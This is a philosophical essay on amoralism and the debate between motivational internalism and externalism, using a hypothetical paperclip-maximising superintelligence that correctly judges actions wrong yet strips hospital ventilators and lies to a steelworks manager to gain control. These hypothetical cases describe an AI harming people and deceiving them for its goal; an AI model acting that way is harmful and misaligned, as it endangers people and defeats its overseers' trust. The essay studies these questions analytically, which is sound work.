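# The amoralist and inverted-commas moral judgment as descriptions of an AI that knows right from wrong and does not care

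## An AI that can tell right from wrong and is not moved

In moral philosophy, an amoralist is someone who appears to make sincere moral judgments but is not moved by them at all. Amoralists agree that cruelty is wrong and can explain why, but have no desire to avoid it. David Brink holds that they judge cruelty to be wrong just as everyone else does and lack only the desire to act on the judgment, but R. M. Hare held that they make no moral judgment of their own and use the word "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong. He called this the "inverted commas" use of a moral word, as if the word stood between quotation marks. The debate began with human beings, but it applies just as directly to a kind of machine that writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have worried about for more than a decade.

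Suppose engineers build a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at every intellectual task, and its only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. It can correctly judge whether any action is right or wrong. Philosophers would say that it knows the extension of "wrong", the set of things to which the word correctly applies. It can also explain each verdict. If asked about melting down a hospital's ventilators for wire, it answers that this would be wrong, because the patients would suffocate and no quantity of wire could justify that to them. It then melts down the ventilators without hesitation, having made no factual mistake. We can call this system the unmoved AI, because its correct moral judgments give it no motivation to act on them.

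### Where the picture comes from

Nick Bostrom, who came up with the paperclip maker, argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He also imagined an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and one that calculates digits of pi forever. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is less than many philosophers mean by "rationality". He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but observes that the man could still be a superb planner. He allows a few exceptions to the thesis (a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might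 not stay intelligent for long), but none of them rules out the paperclip maker.

The orthogonality thesis leaves open how much the paperclip maker knows about ethics. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung writes that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering questions about what one ought to do, and at writing ethics papers, and still not care what it ought to do. His example is an AI that says killing is wrong and then immediately turns all humans into paperclips.

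Since the early 2010s, discussions of AI safety have used the related image of a genie that knows exactly what its owner meant by a wish and does not care. The image is a reply to the natural objection that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see that nobody who asked for paperclips wanted people killed to make them. The machine may well see this, but its builders fixed its goal at the start, when they understood human values much less well than the finished machine will. Its later understanding gives it no motive to exchange that goal for the one they had in mind. The genie differs slightly from the unmoved AI because it disregards what its owner meant, which could be wicked, rather than what is right. In both cases, better knowledge does not by itself change the goal.

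### Judgments, beliefs and desires

A moral judgment is the state of mind of someone who takes an action to be right or wrong, or an outcome to be good or bad. It differs from the sentence that expresses it. An actor on stage can say "murder is wrong" without judging anything, and people make many moral judgments that they never voice. Everyone agrees that the unmoved AI produces moral sentences, but they dispute whether those sentences express moral judgments.

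People are usually motivated to do what they judge to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes how a woman who judges it right to keep a promise ordinarily feels some motivation to keep it, and how that motivation ordinarily shifts to helping a stranger in need if she becomes convinced that she should do that instead. Beliefs about medicine do not motivate people in this way. She can believe that an antibiotic cures a certain infection and have no inclination to act on that belief until she catches the infection and wants to be well.

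Motivational internalism is the view that making a moral judgment is necessarily connected to being motivated by it. Internalists mean this as a claim about concepts, not a prediction about what moral judgments will cause. On their view, a state of mind without the connection does not count as a moral judgment, much as a woman who never married does not count as a widow. Motivational externalists deny this and hold that moral judgments motivate only when a separate desire joins them, such as a desire to be a decent person. Externalists can grant that nearly everyone has some such desire, perhaps because sympathy runs deep in human nature. A machine need not have human nature, so on this view nothing guarantees that it will have the desire. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, whose figures Dung reports, about 41% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality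 is) accepted or leaned towards internalism and about 45% towards externalism.

The argument also involves cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false. Noncognitivists think they are closer to desires, or that moral sentences work like disguised commands. Another view involved is the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, which holds that beliefs alone never motivate and that action also needs a desire, which no belief entails. Its defenders point out that failing to match the world is a fault in a belief but not in a desire. If the street is dry, my belief that it is raining is mistaken, but nothing is wrong with my wanting rain. Swartzer's *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression* describes the Humean theory combined with externalism as a dominant position in moral psychology.

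Cognitivism, internalism and the Humean theory are each attractive, and it is hard to hold all of them at once. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates the difficulty that gave his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* its title. It consists of three propositions:

1. A judgment that it is right for me to do something expresses a belief about an objective matter of fact.
2. Someone who judges that it is right to do something is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
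3. People are motivated to act just when they have a suitable desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and beliefs and desires are, in Hume's phrase, "distinct existences".

If a man judges that he ought to give money to famine relief, cognitivism implies that his judgment is a belief, and internalism implies that he therefore has some motivation to give. But according to the Humean theory, that motivation requires a desire, and no belief can guarantee that he has one. The three claims therefore appear to conflict. A. J. Ayer rejected cognitivism, Philippa Foot rejected internalism, and John McDowell rejected the Humean theory. Smith keeps all three and argues that they are consistent. He holds that a moral judgment is a belief about what we would all want if we were fully rational, and that a rational person who has this belief will acquire the matching desire.

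If Ayer is right, an AI unmoved by right and wrong makes no moral judgments, because making one requires an attitude it lacks. If Foot is right, the AI may know everything about right and wrong. On McDowell's approach, an agent who sees a situation as a virtuous person sees it will be moved, so the AI's indifference is a sign that it has missed something, even if it labels actions right and wrong accurately.

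### How tight the connection is

Internalists also disagree about how strong the connection between moral judgment and motivation is. Eggers (2015), in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, defends the simplest version, unconditional internalism. On this view, anyone who judges an act to be wrong is always motivated to some extent to refrain from it, even if every other desire they have outweighs that motivation. Conditional internalism limits the claim to people who are practically rational, psychologically normal, or virtuous, depending on the version. Much of the recent literature prefers a conditional version, because depressed people often seem to know what they ought to do without being motivated to do it.

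The proviso matters more for machines than for most people. Unconditional internalists have to deny that the unmoved AI makes moral judgments, while conditional internalists can say that it makes them but fails the condition. An AI that cares only about paperclips is not psychologically normal by human standards. Whether it is practically rational depends on whether rationality requires more than efficiently pursuing the goals one already has.

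A still looser version, community internalism, requires only that moral judgments have a link to motivation somewhere in the judge's community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this loosening with the example of a woman who works for the sick and poor for twenty years, decides that she has done enough, and still judges that she ought to help although she no longer feels moved to. It seems harsh to say that she has stopped making moral judgments. Her own earlier motivation can supply the link, but in the community version other people's motivation can too, so a single unmoved AI living among humans who do care might also count as making moral judgments.

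Philosophers use "strong" and "weak" internalism in incompatible ways. Dung calls the unconditional view "strong". Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, follows Brink in calling the same view "weak". He keeps "strong" for the claim that a moral judgment always provides enough motivation to produce the action, which he thinks is plainly false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records an older usage, in which "strong" internalists think that a moral judgment motivates on its own, without the help of a desire. The terms "unconditional" and "conditional" avoid this confusion.

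### Who is not an amoralist

Many people fail to do what they call right, but few of them are amoralists, partly because an amoralist's indifference has to be complete. Lenman points out that someone who thinks swearing is wrong might swear all day and still raise her children not to, or vote for a No Swearing Party. She may be a hypocrite, but her judgment still motivates some of what she does. Similarly, an AI that stripped the hospital for wire but used its spare capacity to persuade other machines not to do the same would have some moral motivation.

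Weak-willed people are not indifferent either. A man who thinks he ought to visit his sick mother but stays on the sofa typically struggles with himself and wishes he were different. Eggers notes that Smith places the failure between judgment and motivation, so the man might have no motivation to go, while Lenman and others place it between motivation and action, so he wants to go but doesn't. Weakness of will is a counterexample to unconditional internalism only if Smith is right. The AI counterpart is a system whose objective gives some small weight to acting rightly, but never enough to outweigh making paperclips.

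Depression affects much more than moral motivation. A severely depressed woman may judge that she ought to help a friend but do nothing, and she may also not eat or answer the telephone. Amoralists have plenty of energy for other things. The AI counterpart of the depressed woman is a program that classifies actions as right or wrong but has no goals at all.

People drawn to evil are less like the amoralist than they seem, because they care a great deal about right and wrong. Orsi, in *Perverse Reasons*, cites Augustine's confession that he and some other boys stole a load of pears for the pleasure of doing what was forbidden, barely tasted them and threw them to the hogs. Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, discusses the Marquis de Sade's villains, including Eugenie (an example he credits to a paper by G. Rosen), and Aaron in Shakespeare's *Titus Andronicus*, who goes to his death repenting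 of any good deed he may have done. Joyce thinks such characters are a bigger problem for internalists than amoralists are. To explain what Sade's villains do, we have to credit them with real moral judgments, since they would presumably give up their cruelties if they came to think them permissible.

We can test for this by asking what an AI would do if making paperclips turned out to be morally required. A good AI would start making them. An evil AI, which aims to do wrong and uses its knowledge of ethics to work out how, would stop. The unmoved AI would label making paperclips as required and carry on as before.

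Lastly, some people think that nothing is wrong, so they have no judgment of wrongness to ignore. The best-known position of this kind is J. L. Mackie's error theory, which holds that ordinary moral talk is an attempt to describe requirements that belong to the nature of things, and that there are no such requirements. Joyce explains it with the Polynesian word "tapu", which involves a sort of pollution that passes from objects to people by contact and that ritual washing can remove. A European explorer who didn't believe in such pollution could still learn what the islanders called tapu, and could even say "that is tapu" himself if he meant only that it was tapu for them. The AI counterpart is a system that has concluded that no action is wrong, and that predicts which ones people will call wrong. If Mackie is right, an AI that called the stripping of the hospital wrong would be making a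 mistake. The case of the unmoved AI assumes that some actions really are wrong.

### One machine, two descriptions

It is hard to establish that an agent is unmoved. Eggers argues that people's actions reveal only their strongest motivation, not whether they also had a weaker one. He therefore imagines a choice in which nothing else is at stake. A man who thinks lying is wrong can press one of two buttons to decide whether the inhabitants of a distant planet will be honest with each other or will often lie. He will never live there, nobody will find out what he chose, and he feels no compassion for anyone. Even the faintest moral motivation ought to tip him towards honesty. Eggers doubts that anyone could run this experiment on human beings, because some other motive might always be at work. But the thought experiment is easy to adapt to the paperclip maker. We could offer it two futures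 with exactly the same number of paperclips, in one of which people suffer horribly. An unmoved AI would have no preference between them, so if the paperclip maker reliably picks the kinder future because that one is right, it had some moral motivation all along.

Suppose the AI has no preference. On Brink's description, it makes real moral judgments. It believes that stripping the hospital is wrong, in the same sense that a nurse on the ward does, and lacks only the desire to act on that belief. On Hare and Smith's description, it makes no moral judgments. It either reports what others call "wrong", as the explorer did with "tapu", or uses moral words without understanding them.

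Asking the AI which of these is true of it would not help, for a reason Joyce gives in the human case. Since amoralists never act on their supposed moral judgments, our only reason to think they make any is that they say so, and people are notoriously poor reporters of their own states of mind. When an amoralist says that she knows keeping her promises is correct but feels unmoved, an internalist can always take her to mean that most people think it correct. An internalist can take the AI's remark about the ventilators, and anything it says in reply, the same way. Brink's description and its rival both fit the AI's correct labels, its good explanations, and what happens to the hospital.

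## Brink's amoralist: a real moral judgment without motivation

David Brink argued for externalism as part of a defence of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Klassen explains in *The Case for Externalism in Moral Theory* that two well-known arguments against moral facts rely on internalism. One is that a person can be indifferent to any fact but not to a moral judgment, so moral judgments cannot be about facts. The other, which J. L. Mackie made famous, is that moral facts would have to give everyone a reason to act, whatever they wanted, and such facts would be very strange. Most philosophers who use these arguments give up realism. Brink grants that it is hard to be both a realist and an internalist, but he gives up internalism instead.

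Brink begins *Externalist Moral Realism* (1989), a chapter of his book *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*, by agreeing that people think about morality in order to decide what to do. He also agrees that it would be odd to accept a moral claim about an issue and be completely indifferent to that issue. But being very odd does not make such indifference impossible.

### The argument from the amoralist

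Brink takes internalism to have three parts. Moral considerations necessarily motivate people or give them reasons to act. We can know this a priori, just by understanding the concept of morality. And since the concept alone settles the matter, it cannot depend on what morality turns out to require, on what people are like, or on what it is to be rational. Anyone who denies one or more of these claims is an externalist in his sense. He argues against internalism about reasons as well as about motives, but the unmoved AI is mainly a problem about motives. There his argument is short:

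1. If internalism is true, the idea of someone who makes a genuine moral judgment and is not moved by it at all makes no sense, just as the idea of a married bachelor makes no sense.
2. We can coherently imagine such a person.
3. So internalism is false.

The argument needs only a coherent story about an amoralist, not a real one, so it depends almost entirely on the second premise. In a 1986 paper, Brink wrote that we can imagine someone who regards certain demands as moral demands, and not just as demands that society calls moral, "and yet remains unmoved". The speaker in *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* (2005), a blog post in Brink's defence, agrees that one action would be right, says that he doesn't care about morality, and chooses another because it is better for him. Most people who heard this would be shocked by his character but would understand him, whereas they would ask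 what he meant if he said that his bachelor neighbour was married.

Internalists usually reply that the speaker is using "right" in inverted commas. Brink thinks this fails to take the amoralist seriously. Sceptics have long asked "Why should I be moral?", and philosophers have long tried to answer them. According to the blog post, the sceptic accepts that morality requires something of him and wants to know what other reason he has to do it. He is not asking the silly question of why he morally ought to do what he morally ought to do. If internalists reply that the concept of morality already includes a reason, they have defined his question away, and he will be no more inclined to keep his promises.

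Brink names some sceptics whom he thinks philosophers have taken seriously, including Thrasymachus in Plato's *Republic* and the Fool in Hobbes's *Leviathan*. Klassen doubts that Thrasymachus supports Brink's case. Thrasymachus says that injustice is a virtue because it benefits the unjust person. This assumes that a virtue must be worth having, which is closer to internalism than to Brink's view. Later in the dialogue, Glaucon and Adeimantus ask whether people have more reason to be just than unjust, whereas an amoralist would have to doubt that they have any reason to be just. Brink's historical evidence is therefore weaker than he suggests, but his second premise requires only that the amoralist be conceivable.

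Lenman objects that Brink's argument begs the question, since amoralists are conceivable only if externalism is true. He is right that the argument is not a proof. We can imagine a man who says that an act is wrong and then does it cheerfully, but an internalist will deny that he judged it wrong. Still, most listeners would accept that he judged it wrong, which is some evidence about how the concept of moral judgment works.

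Another complaint is that Brink's target is too narrow. Bartkowiak, in *The Role of Internalism in Moral Theory*, argues that the most plausible internalists, such as W. D. Falk and Bernard Williams, do not rest their case on the concept of morality. They hold that a person has an obligation to do something only if she has some motive to do it, or could reach one by reasoning from the motives she has. Bartkowiak defends this view on the grounds that nobody can act without a motive and nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. If no amount of reasoning could lead the unmoved AI from wanting paperclips to sparing the hospital, the view implies that it has no obligation to spare the hospital, and that it is mistaken when it says that it would be acting wrongly by stripping the hospital. Brink's argument does not refute this view. But the view does not show that the AI makes no moral judgments,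 since a mistaken moral judgment is still a moral judgment.

### Sympathy, and minds without it

If moral judgments don't motivate by their nature, Brink has to explain why they nearly always do. He argues that much of morality is about how we treat other people, and if Hume was right that sympathy is deep and widely shared, the great majority of people will want, at least to some extent, to do as morality asks. In a passage that *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* quotes, Brink concludes that moral motivation can be "widespread and predictable" without being necessary, universal or strong enough to override everything else. Similarly, nearly all of us feel disgust at rotting meat, but vultures don't, and the disgust is not part of the concept of rotting meat.

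A mind that does not share human nature may be in the vulture's position. The paperclip maker has no sympathy unless its builders gave it some, and nothing it wants depends on whether the patients can breathe. On Brink's view, human amoralists should be rare because they lack something nearly everyone has, but this gives us no reason to expect an AI that is unmoved by its moral judgments to be rare.

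Lenman thinks the appeal to human nature undermines Brink's argument, which began with a person who has moral beliefs but no motivation to act on them. If human nature ties moral belief closely to motivation, such a person becomes hard to imagine. This is a fair point about human amoralists, but it does not make it harder to imagine an AI without human nature that has moral beliefs and is unmoved by them. An externalist might therefore do better to argue from the AI than from Thrasymachus, though she would still have to explain what the AI's moral beliefs amount to.

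### Patrick and Patricia

Brink's amoralist is a problematic example because the description of the case already includes a genuine moral judgment. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir tried to avoid this problem in her 1999 article *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation*. In a 2001 reply to her critics, she stresses that she described her own example in terms both sides could accept, by reporting only what an observer would see.

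In the example, which Bromwich quotes in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, a woman called Virginia has risked her social position to help a politically persecuted stranger. She meets Patrick, who could help another such stranger at no apparent risk to himself, and appeals to his compassion. He tells her wearily that he has no inclination to concern himself with the plight of strangers. She then argues that he has a moral obligation to help and that the injustice is enormous. Patrick readily agrees but still can't be bothered, and he never shows any regret. When Virginia points out that he would lose almost nothing by helping, he replies that what he would lose isn't really the issue.

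Svavarsdóttir adds background that makes it harder to explain Patrick away. He is brave, and honest to the point of cruelty, and he has nothing to gain by misleading Virginia. If people press him, he discusses moral questions intelligently and at length, and he seems to reach his own conclusions about controversial policies. He usually ends these conversations by saying that he gave up trying to live by moral standards long ago.

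Internalists can say that Patrick doesn't judge that he ought to help, or that he has a faint motivation to help that something else outweighs. Externalists can say that he means what he says and has no desire to be moral. Svavarsdóttir finds the externalist explanation more plausible, but her argument relies only on the fact that internalists have to rule it out for Patrick and everyone else, whatever the evidence. In an empirical investigation, anyone who excludes a hypothesis that is not obviously unreasonable has to argue for excluding it. Internalists can't simply say that the concept of a moral judgment excludes this one, because that is the point in dispute.

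Investigators of the unmoved AI would face the same choice. Suppose they could follow all of its planning and found that it reached the right verdict about the hospital, but that the verdict didn't affect anything it then did. One natural hypothesis would be that it believes stripping the hospital is wrong and doesn't care. An internalist who accepts no exceptions would have to reject that hypothesis before looking at the evidence.

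Johnson (2001) thinks that Virginia's behaviour is evidence against externalism. Virginia can see that Patrick has no desire to be moral, yet she keeps appealing to moral considerations, as most of us would. This would be pointless if she thought that such considerations moved only people with that desire, so Johnson concludes that she must think they are motivating in themselves. Svavarsdóttir replies that many of us do give up on people like Patrick, and that those who persist may hope he will begin to feel something if they describe the injustice vividly enough. Her explanation seems better to me because it also predicts when people would stop. Engineers might describe the suffocating patients to the paperclip maker once or twice, but they would try to turn it off once they understood how its goal worked.

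Bromwich's own reply changes the example. Patrick has a twin sister, Patricia, who could also help without risk but had not heard about these strangers. Virginia tells her about them and says that she has a moral obligation to help. Patricia agrees, feels motivated, and joins in. Internalists can accept both that her judgment moved her by itself and that she had a separate desire to be moral. Externalists, however, have to deny that her judgment necessarily moved her. This time they exclude a hypothesis, so the burden of proof passes to them. Bromwich concludes that Svavarsdóttir gets her result only because she chose Patrick as her example.

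The two cases are not quite parallel. An externalist can agree with an internalist about everything that happened to Patricia, including that her new belief led directly to a desire to help. The externalist denies only that the belief had to produce the desire, which is a claim about every possible person who might make that judgment. In Patrick's case, internalists have to rule out a claim about Patrick's own state of mind. I therefore think Svavarsdóttir's argument survives but achieves less than it may seem to, because internalists could meet the burden of proof it places on them. Bromwich notes that many internalists have independent reasons for thinking that moral judgments are more like desires than beliefs. If those reasons are good, internalists can use them to explain without circularity why Patrick has not made a moral judgment.

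Bromwich also suspects that examples like Patrick impress us because we assume that anyone who applies moral words correctly must understand them. She argues against this with a case from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A man whom she calls Albert can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone else, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, and that most of them would collapse if people sat on them. He knows the extension of "sofa" but doesn't understand what a sofa is. In the same way, an AI could sort every action correctly into right and wrong without understanding what wrongness is. (Smith makes a related point with colour words.)

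This shows that correct sorting is not enough for understanding. But Albert's misunderstanding becomes obvious as soon as he talks about sofas, whereas Patrick says nothing odd about morality, and neither does an AI that explains why the patients' deaths matter more than the wire. Bromwich accepts this difference. She claims only that externalists have to do more than point to correct use, not that every amoralist has a strange theory like Albert's.

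### Is the desire to do right a fetish?

Smith's best-known objection to externalism, from *The Moral Problem*, is about good people rather than amoralists. When good and strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, describes Smith's example of a lifelong libertarian voter. A friend convinces her that voting for the social democrats would be right, and she becomes motivated to do so. On the externalist view, her new judgment does not guarantee a new motive, so some desire she already had must explain the change. It can't be her desire to vote for the libertarians, and Smith thinks it could only be a general desire to do whatever is right.

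He relies on a distinction between two kinds of desire. Someone who wants a sloop may want any sloop, or she may want a particular boat in the harbour. Similarly, someone may want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, or she may want to do particular things that are in fact right, such as comforting a friend, without thinking about rightness. Philosophers call the general desire *de dicto* and the particular ones *de re*.

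Smith argues that a person whose moral motivation all came from a general desire to do what is right would not be good. Good people care directly about honesty, justice and the wellbeing of their friends and children. In an example that goes back to Williams, a man can save either his wife or a stranger. If he wants to save his wife only because he wants to do what is right and has concluded that saving her is right, he has had "one thought too many". Smith calls such motivation "a fetish or moral vice", as *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation* (Strandberg 2007) quotes him. If externalism implies that all good people are like this husband, it must be false. On Smith's own view, rational people acquire desires that match their moral judgments without relying on the general desire.

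Lillehammer points out that the husband has not changed his mind about anything, so we can learn little from his case about people who have. He offers instead the case of a man who has always thought that morality requires few sacrifices, and then becomes convinced that it requires him to give up everything he has, perhaps even his life. The man can't yet bring himself to want this for its own sake, but he does it because he wants to do what is right. He seems admirable, or at least not a fetishist. Lillehammer also describes a woman at a party who is tired of her husband and tempted to have an affair. For the moment she is indifferent to her husband's feelings, and only her general desire to do right holds her back. In another case, a father knows that his son is a murderer and will be executed if the father goes to the police. If the father judges that he ought to go, and goes, it would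 be strange to insist that a good man in his position must have a direct desire to send his son to his death.

Other replies defend the general desire. Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, reports Jonas Olson's suggestion that it can work as a "safety device" for occasions when direct concern runs out. Bosco adds that we don't usually find such desires objectionable outside morality. A woman who wants to do whatever is good for her health may give up butter on her doctor's advice and go back to it when the advice changes, and nobody would accuse her of making a fetish of health. Svavarsdóttir never claimed that the desire to be moral is the only moral desire good people have. They can care about their friends directly and also want to do what is right.

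Strandberg argues that externalists can often do without the general desire. Suppose a woman refuses to give money to beggars because she thinks they will spend it on drugs, and then comes to believe that they won't. She now judges that she ought to give, and she wants to because she has always wanted to help people in need. Only her belief about how to help has changed. The new motivation is harder to explain when someone changes her view of what makes actions right. For example, she might have thought that the important thing was to encourage people to look after themselves, and now think that it is to relieve their need. Strandberg suggests that such people usually already had some desire that fits their new view. An egoist who converts to altruism, for instance, has probably felt unselfish impulses before. He admits that this will not cover every case.

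James Dreier's proposal, which Bosco also describes, could cover the rest. A good person might have a desire to want whatever is right. When she becomes convinced that she should help beggars, this desire leads her to want to help them for its own sake. Her concern for beggars would then no longer depend on the thought about rightness that prompted it.

Smith's objection therefore seems to me to fail. It would be a defect to care about one's wife only because morality requires it, but externalists don't have to say that good people are like that. Lillehammer argues that Smith's alternative has its own problem. Smith holds that anyone who judges an action to be right and has no motivation to do it is practically irrational, however bad the judgment is. Lillehammer imagines someone who comes to believe that morality requires drowning disabled people at birth. It is hard to see why rationality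 should demand even a slight inclination to do it. Lillehammer suggests that someone motivated by his moral judgments whatever they were would be another kind of moral fetishist.

### What the unmoved AI lacks

Externalists can say that the unmoved AI lacks both direct concern for other people and a desire to do what is right. Patrick lacked both too. Virginia appealed to the first when she tried to rouse his compassion for the stranger, and to the second when she told him about his obligation. If the AI acquired either desire strongly enough to outweigh its interest in wire, it would leave the ventilators alone.

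The two desires would produce different AIs, however. If the AI wanted to do whatever was right, it could act on all its moral knowledge at once, including on questions its builders had never considered. It would also act on any mistaken moral conclusion it reached, as in Lillehammer's example of the drownings. The unmoved AI makes no such mistakes, but only because we have stipulated that it sorts actions correctly. If it cared directly about people, it would spare the patients because they would suffocate, which is the reason it already gives, and a bad moral theory would not so easily change its mind. But if it then discovered that it also had obligations to animals, its concern for people would give it no motive to fulfil them. Dreier's desire to want whatever is right would give it direct concerns that grew with its moral knowledge, though mistaken moral beliefs would make those concerns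 misguided.

Wallace (2001) accepts that Patrick is possible but objects that Svavarsdóttir makes moral motivation an "optional extra", like a liking for clams. He thinks moral considerations are reasons for everyone, and that people who deliberate correctly and are otherwise rational will be motivated by them. On his view, Patrick can know that he has an obligation without accepting that it gives him a reason to do anything. An AI like Patrick would also be mistaken about what it has reason to do, even though it judged correctly which acts are wrong.

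Svavarsdóttir replies that a desire can be psychologically optional without being optional in any other sense. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, ought to conclude that the match is off, but she might not. Similarly, an externalist can hold that the paperclip maker ought to want to spare the hospital, and even that it is irrational if it doesn't. The externalist denies only that its indifference shows that it never judged the act to be wrong.

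## Hare's reply: moral words used in inverted commas

On Brink's account, the unmoved AI and a nurse on the ward believe the same thing when each says that stripping the hospital is wrong. Hare would deny this. He thinks the nurse is describing the act and also telling people not to do it, and that a sentence without that instruction is not a moral judgment. He set out this view in *The Language of Morals* (1952) and held it, with adjustments, for the rest of his career.

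### Two kinds of meaning

Suppose a colleague tells you that what Jones did to his sister was wrong. If you and your colleague have similar standards, you learn something about Jones's behaviour, probably that he lied to his sister, hurt her or broke a promise. Hare calls this part of the meaning descriptive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* defines a statement as descriptive to the extent that the factual conditions for its correct application determine its meaning.

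Your colleague is also telling people not to behave as Jones did, which is the prescriptive part of the meaning. A statement has prescriptive meaning if it entails at least one command, either alone or together with some facts. For example, "I ought to visit my mother" entails "Let me visit my mother". Hare means by "entails" that anyone who accepts the first sentence and rejects the second must have misunderstood one of them. Moral prescriptions are also universal. If I say that Fred ought to give money to Oxfam, I have to accept that I ought to give it too if I am ever in exactly Fred's position.

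Telling people to do something is different from trying to get them to do it. Hare's example is a sadistic schoolmaster who orders his boys to keep quiet but hopes they will talk, so that he can beat them. He has still told them to keep quiet. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, concludes from such cases that anyone can prescribe, but only someone who wants the thing done prescribes sincerely. An AI might therefore tell its rivals that they ought not to lie purely because their honesty was useful to it, and its prescription would be as insincere as the schoolmaster's.

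On Hare's view, the unmoved AI cannot sincerely assent to a moral judgment. He thought it a tautology that someone who sincerely assents to a command addressed to himself will carry it out when the time comes, if he is physically and psychologically able to. This claim is stronger than unconditional internalism, which requires only some motivation, and it faces the objection that people often fail to do what they think they ought. Hare at first replied that such people either are psychologically incapable of acting or are using "ought" in a weakened sense. By 1992 he accepted that different things go wrong in different cases. But even if sincere assent required only a little motivation, the unmoved AI would not meet that requirement.

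The exception for incapacity does not cover the AI, even if its builders fixed its goal and sparing the hospital is therefore not in its psychological power. Hare explains having a desire as assenting to a command, so an agent who assents but cannot act must still want to act. The AI has no wish to leave the ventilators alone. A man with a paralysing fear of hospitals, by contrast, may sincerely agree that he ought to visit his mother there, and he will be sorry that he can't.

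### What the speaker leaves out

Hare accepts that people can say "good" and "ought" without prescribing anything. In the inverted-commas use, he writes, we are "alluding to the value-judgements of other people" and making none of our own. He says a word can come to be used this way when people's standards become very settled. They treat their value judgments more and more as plain descriptions, until the standard is "ossified". One of them can then say "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos" and mean only that a visit is necessary to conform to a standard, either that of people in general or that of some group the speaker and hearer both have in mind.

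The sentence keeps its descriptive meaning after this change. The hearer still learns that good manners call for a visit, just as she would from someone who cared about good manners. But the sentence no longer entails a command, so the speaker could add without contradicting himself that he hopes she will stay at home.

Hare distinguishes three things that a person may mean by "I ought to do X":

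1. Most people's standards call for doing X. This reports a fact about society.
2. Not doing X would make me feel that I was failing in a duty. This reports a fact about the speaker's own mind.
3. I ought to do X. This is a value judgment, and it entails "Let me do X".

He calls the first a conscious inverted-commas use and the second an unconscious one, and he allows that a single remark may combine them, or even all three. He also mentions a conventional use, in which someone praises a thing only because everyone else does. That speaker commends the thing in form only, whereas someone who uses a moral word in inverted commas is giving information.

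Rønnow-Rasmussen finds the story about ossified standards puzzling, because having settled standards does not explain why anyone would stop wanting people to live up to them. This is a fair question about human beings, but the unmoved AI never had that motivation, so there is no loss to explain. It could have learned which actions people call wrong, and why, without ever condemning those actions itself.

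### "Deceiving her would be wrong"

Suppose the paperclip maker could get control of a steelworks by lying to the manager. When someone asks about the plan, it replies, "Deceiving her would be wrong," and then lies to her. Hare would take the reply to mean something like "Deceiving her would violate the standard that people generally accept."

That sentence is true if people do accept such a standard, and false if they regard lies of this kind as a normal part of business. The harm to the manager matters to its truth only so far as the standard takes account of it. If public opinion came round to commercial lying, the AI's report would become false, but a person who judged such lying wrong could go on judging it wrong and conclude that the public had been corrupted. Lenman accordingly calls an inverted-commas judgment "an effectively sociological claim". (This creates a difficulty if the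 AI is a better judge of right and wrong than the people it is reporting on.)

Hare's second reading fits the paperclip maker less well. It takes the AI to mean "I have a feeling that deceiving her would be wrong", which is true only if the AI has something like the qualms that a strict upbringing leaves in people. The paperclip maker is not described as having qualms, and if it had them, it might not be wholly unmoved.

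Hare distinguishes a value judgment from the other uses by asking whether the speaker recognises that if he assents to "I ought to do X", he must also assent to the command "Let me do X". The AI may know that ordinary speakers commit themselves in this way. It would then also know that it was not committing itself, and if we asked it to speak strictly, it would switch to "People would call that wrong". If it insisted that it meant exactly what the nurse means, Hare would have to say that it was wrong about its own meaning.

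### The person who makes no moral judgments

In *Moral Thinking* (1981) Hare discusses a different kind of amoralist, who makes no moral judgments and so does not misuse moral words. According to Lebon's *Hare and Moral Thinking*, Hare allows that such a person may either avoid moral words or use them only to say that nothing is required of him, as in "It is not the case that I ought to help." Hare does not think logic can show that either position is mistaken.

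This concession is important because the book's main argument is that anyone who uses "ought" rationally will end up a utilitarian who gives equal weight to equally strong preferences, whoever has them. If the paperclip maker does ask whether it ought to strip the hospital, it needs to know the facts, including how strongly the patients want to go on breathing. Hare argues that it cannot fully know this unless it comes to want, equally strongly, that the ventilator should stay on if it were in a patient's position. Since "ought" is universal, the paperclip maker must prescribe the same thing for the actual case and for the imaginary one in which it is the patient. It therefore has to count the patients' preferences as if they were its own. Unless its desire for wire is stronger than all of their preferences combined, it must conclude that it ought to leave the ventilators alone.

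An amoralist who abstains from moral judgments can accept everything up to the point where "ought" comes in. He may want the ventilator to stay on in the imaginary case where he is the patient, but unless he makes a universal judgment, he need not extend that wish to the actual patients.

Hare objects that abstaining is imprudent. He argues that if we cared only about a child's own interests, we would still bring it up to be moral, partly because people find it hard to seem upright without being so. Lebon is doubtful. A selfish person does best when everyone else is moral and he is not, and second best when everyone is moral. Laws, social disapproval and affection for friends bring morality and self-interest closer together, but acting selfishly is still often in a person's interest. The prudential argument is weaker still for a superintelligence, which might be an excellent liar, have no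 friends, and be too powerful for anyone to punish.

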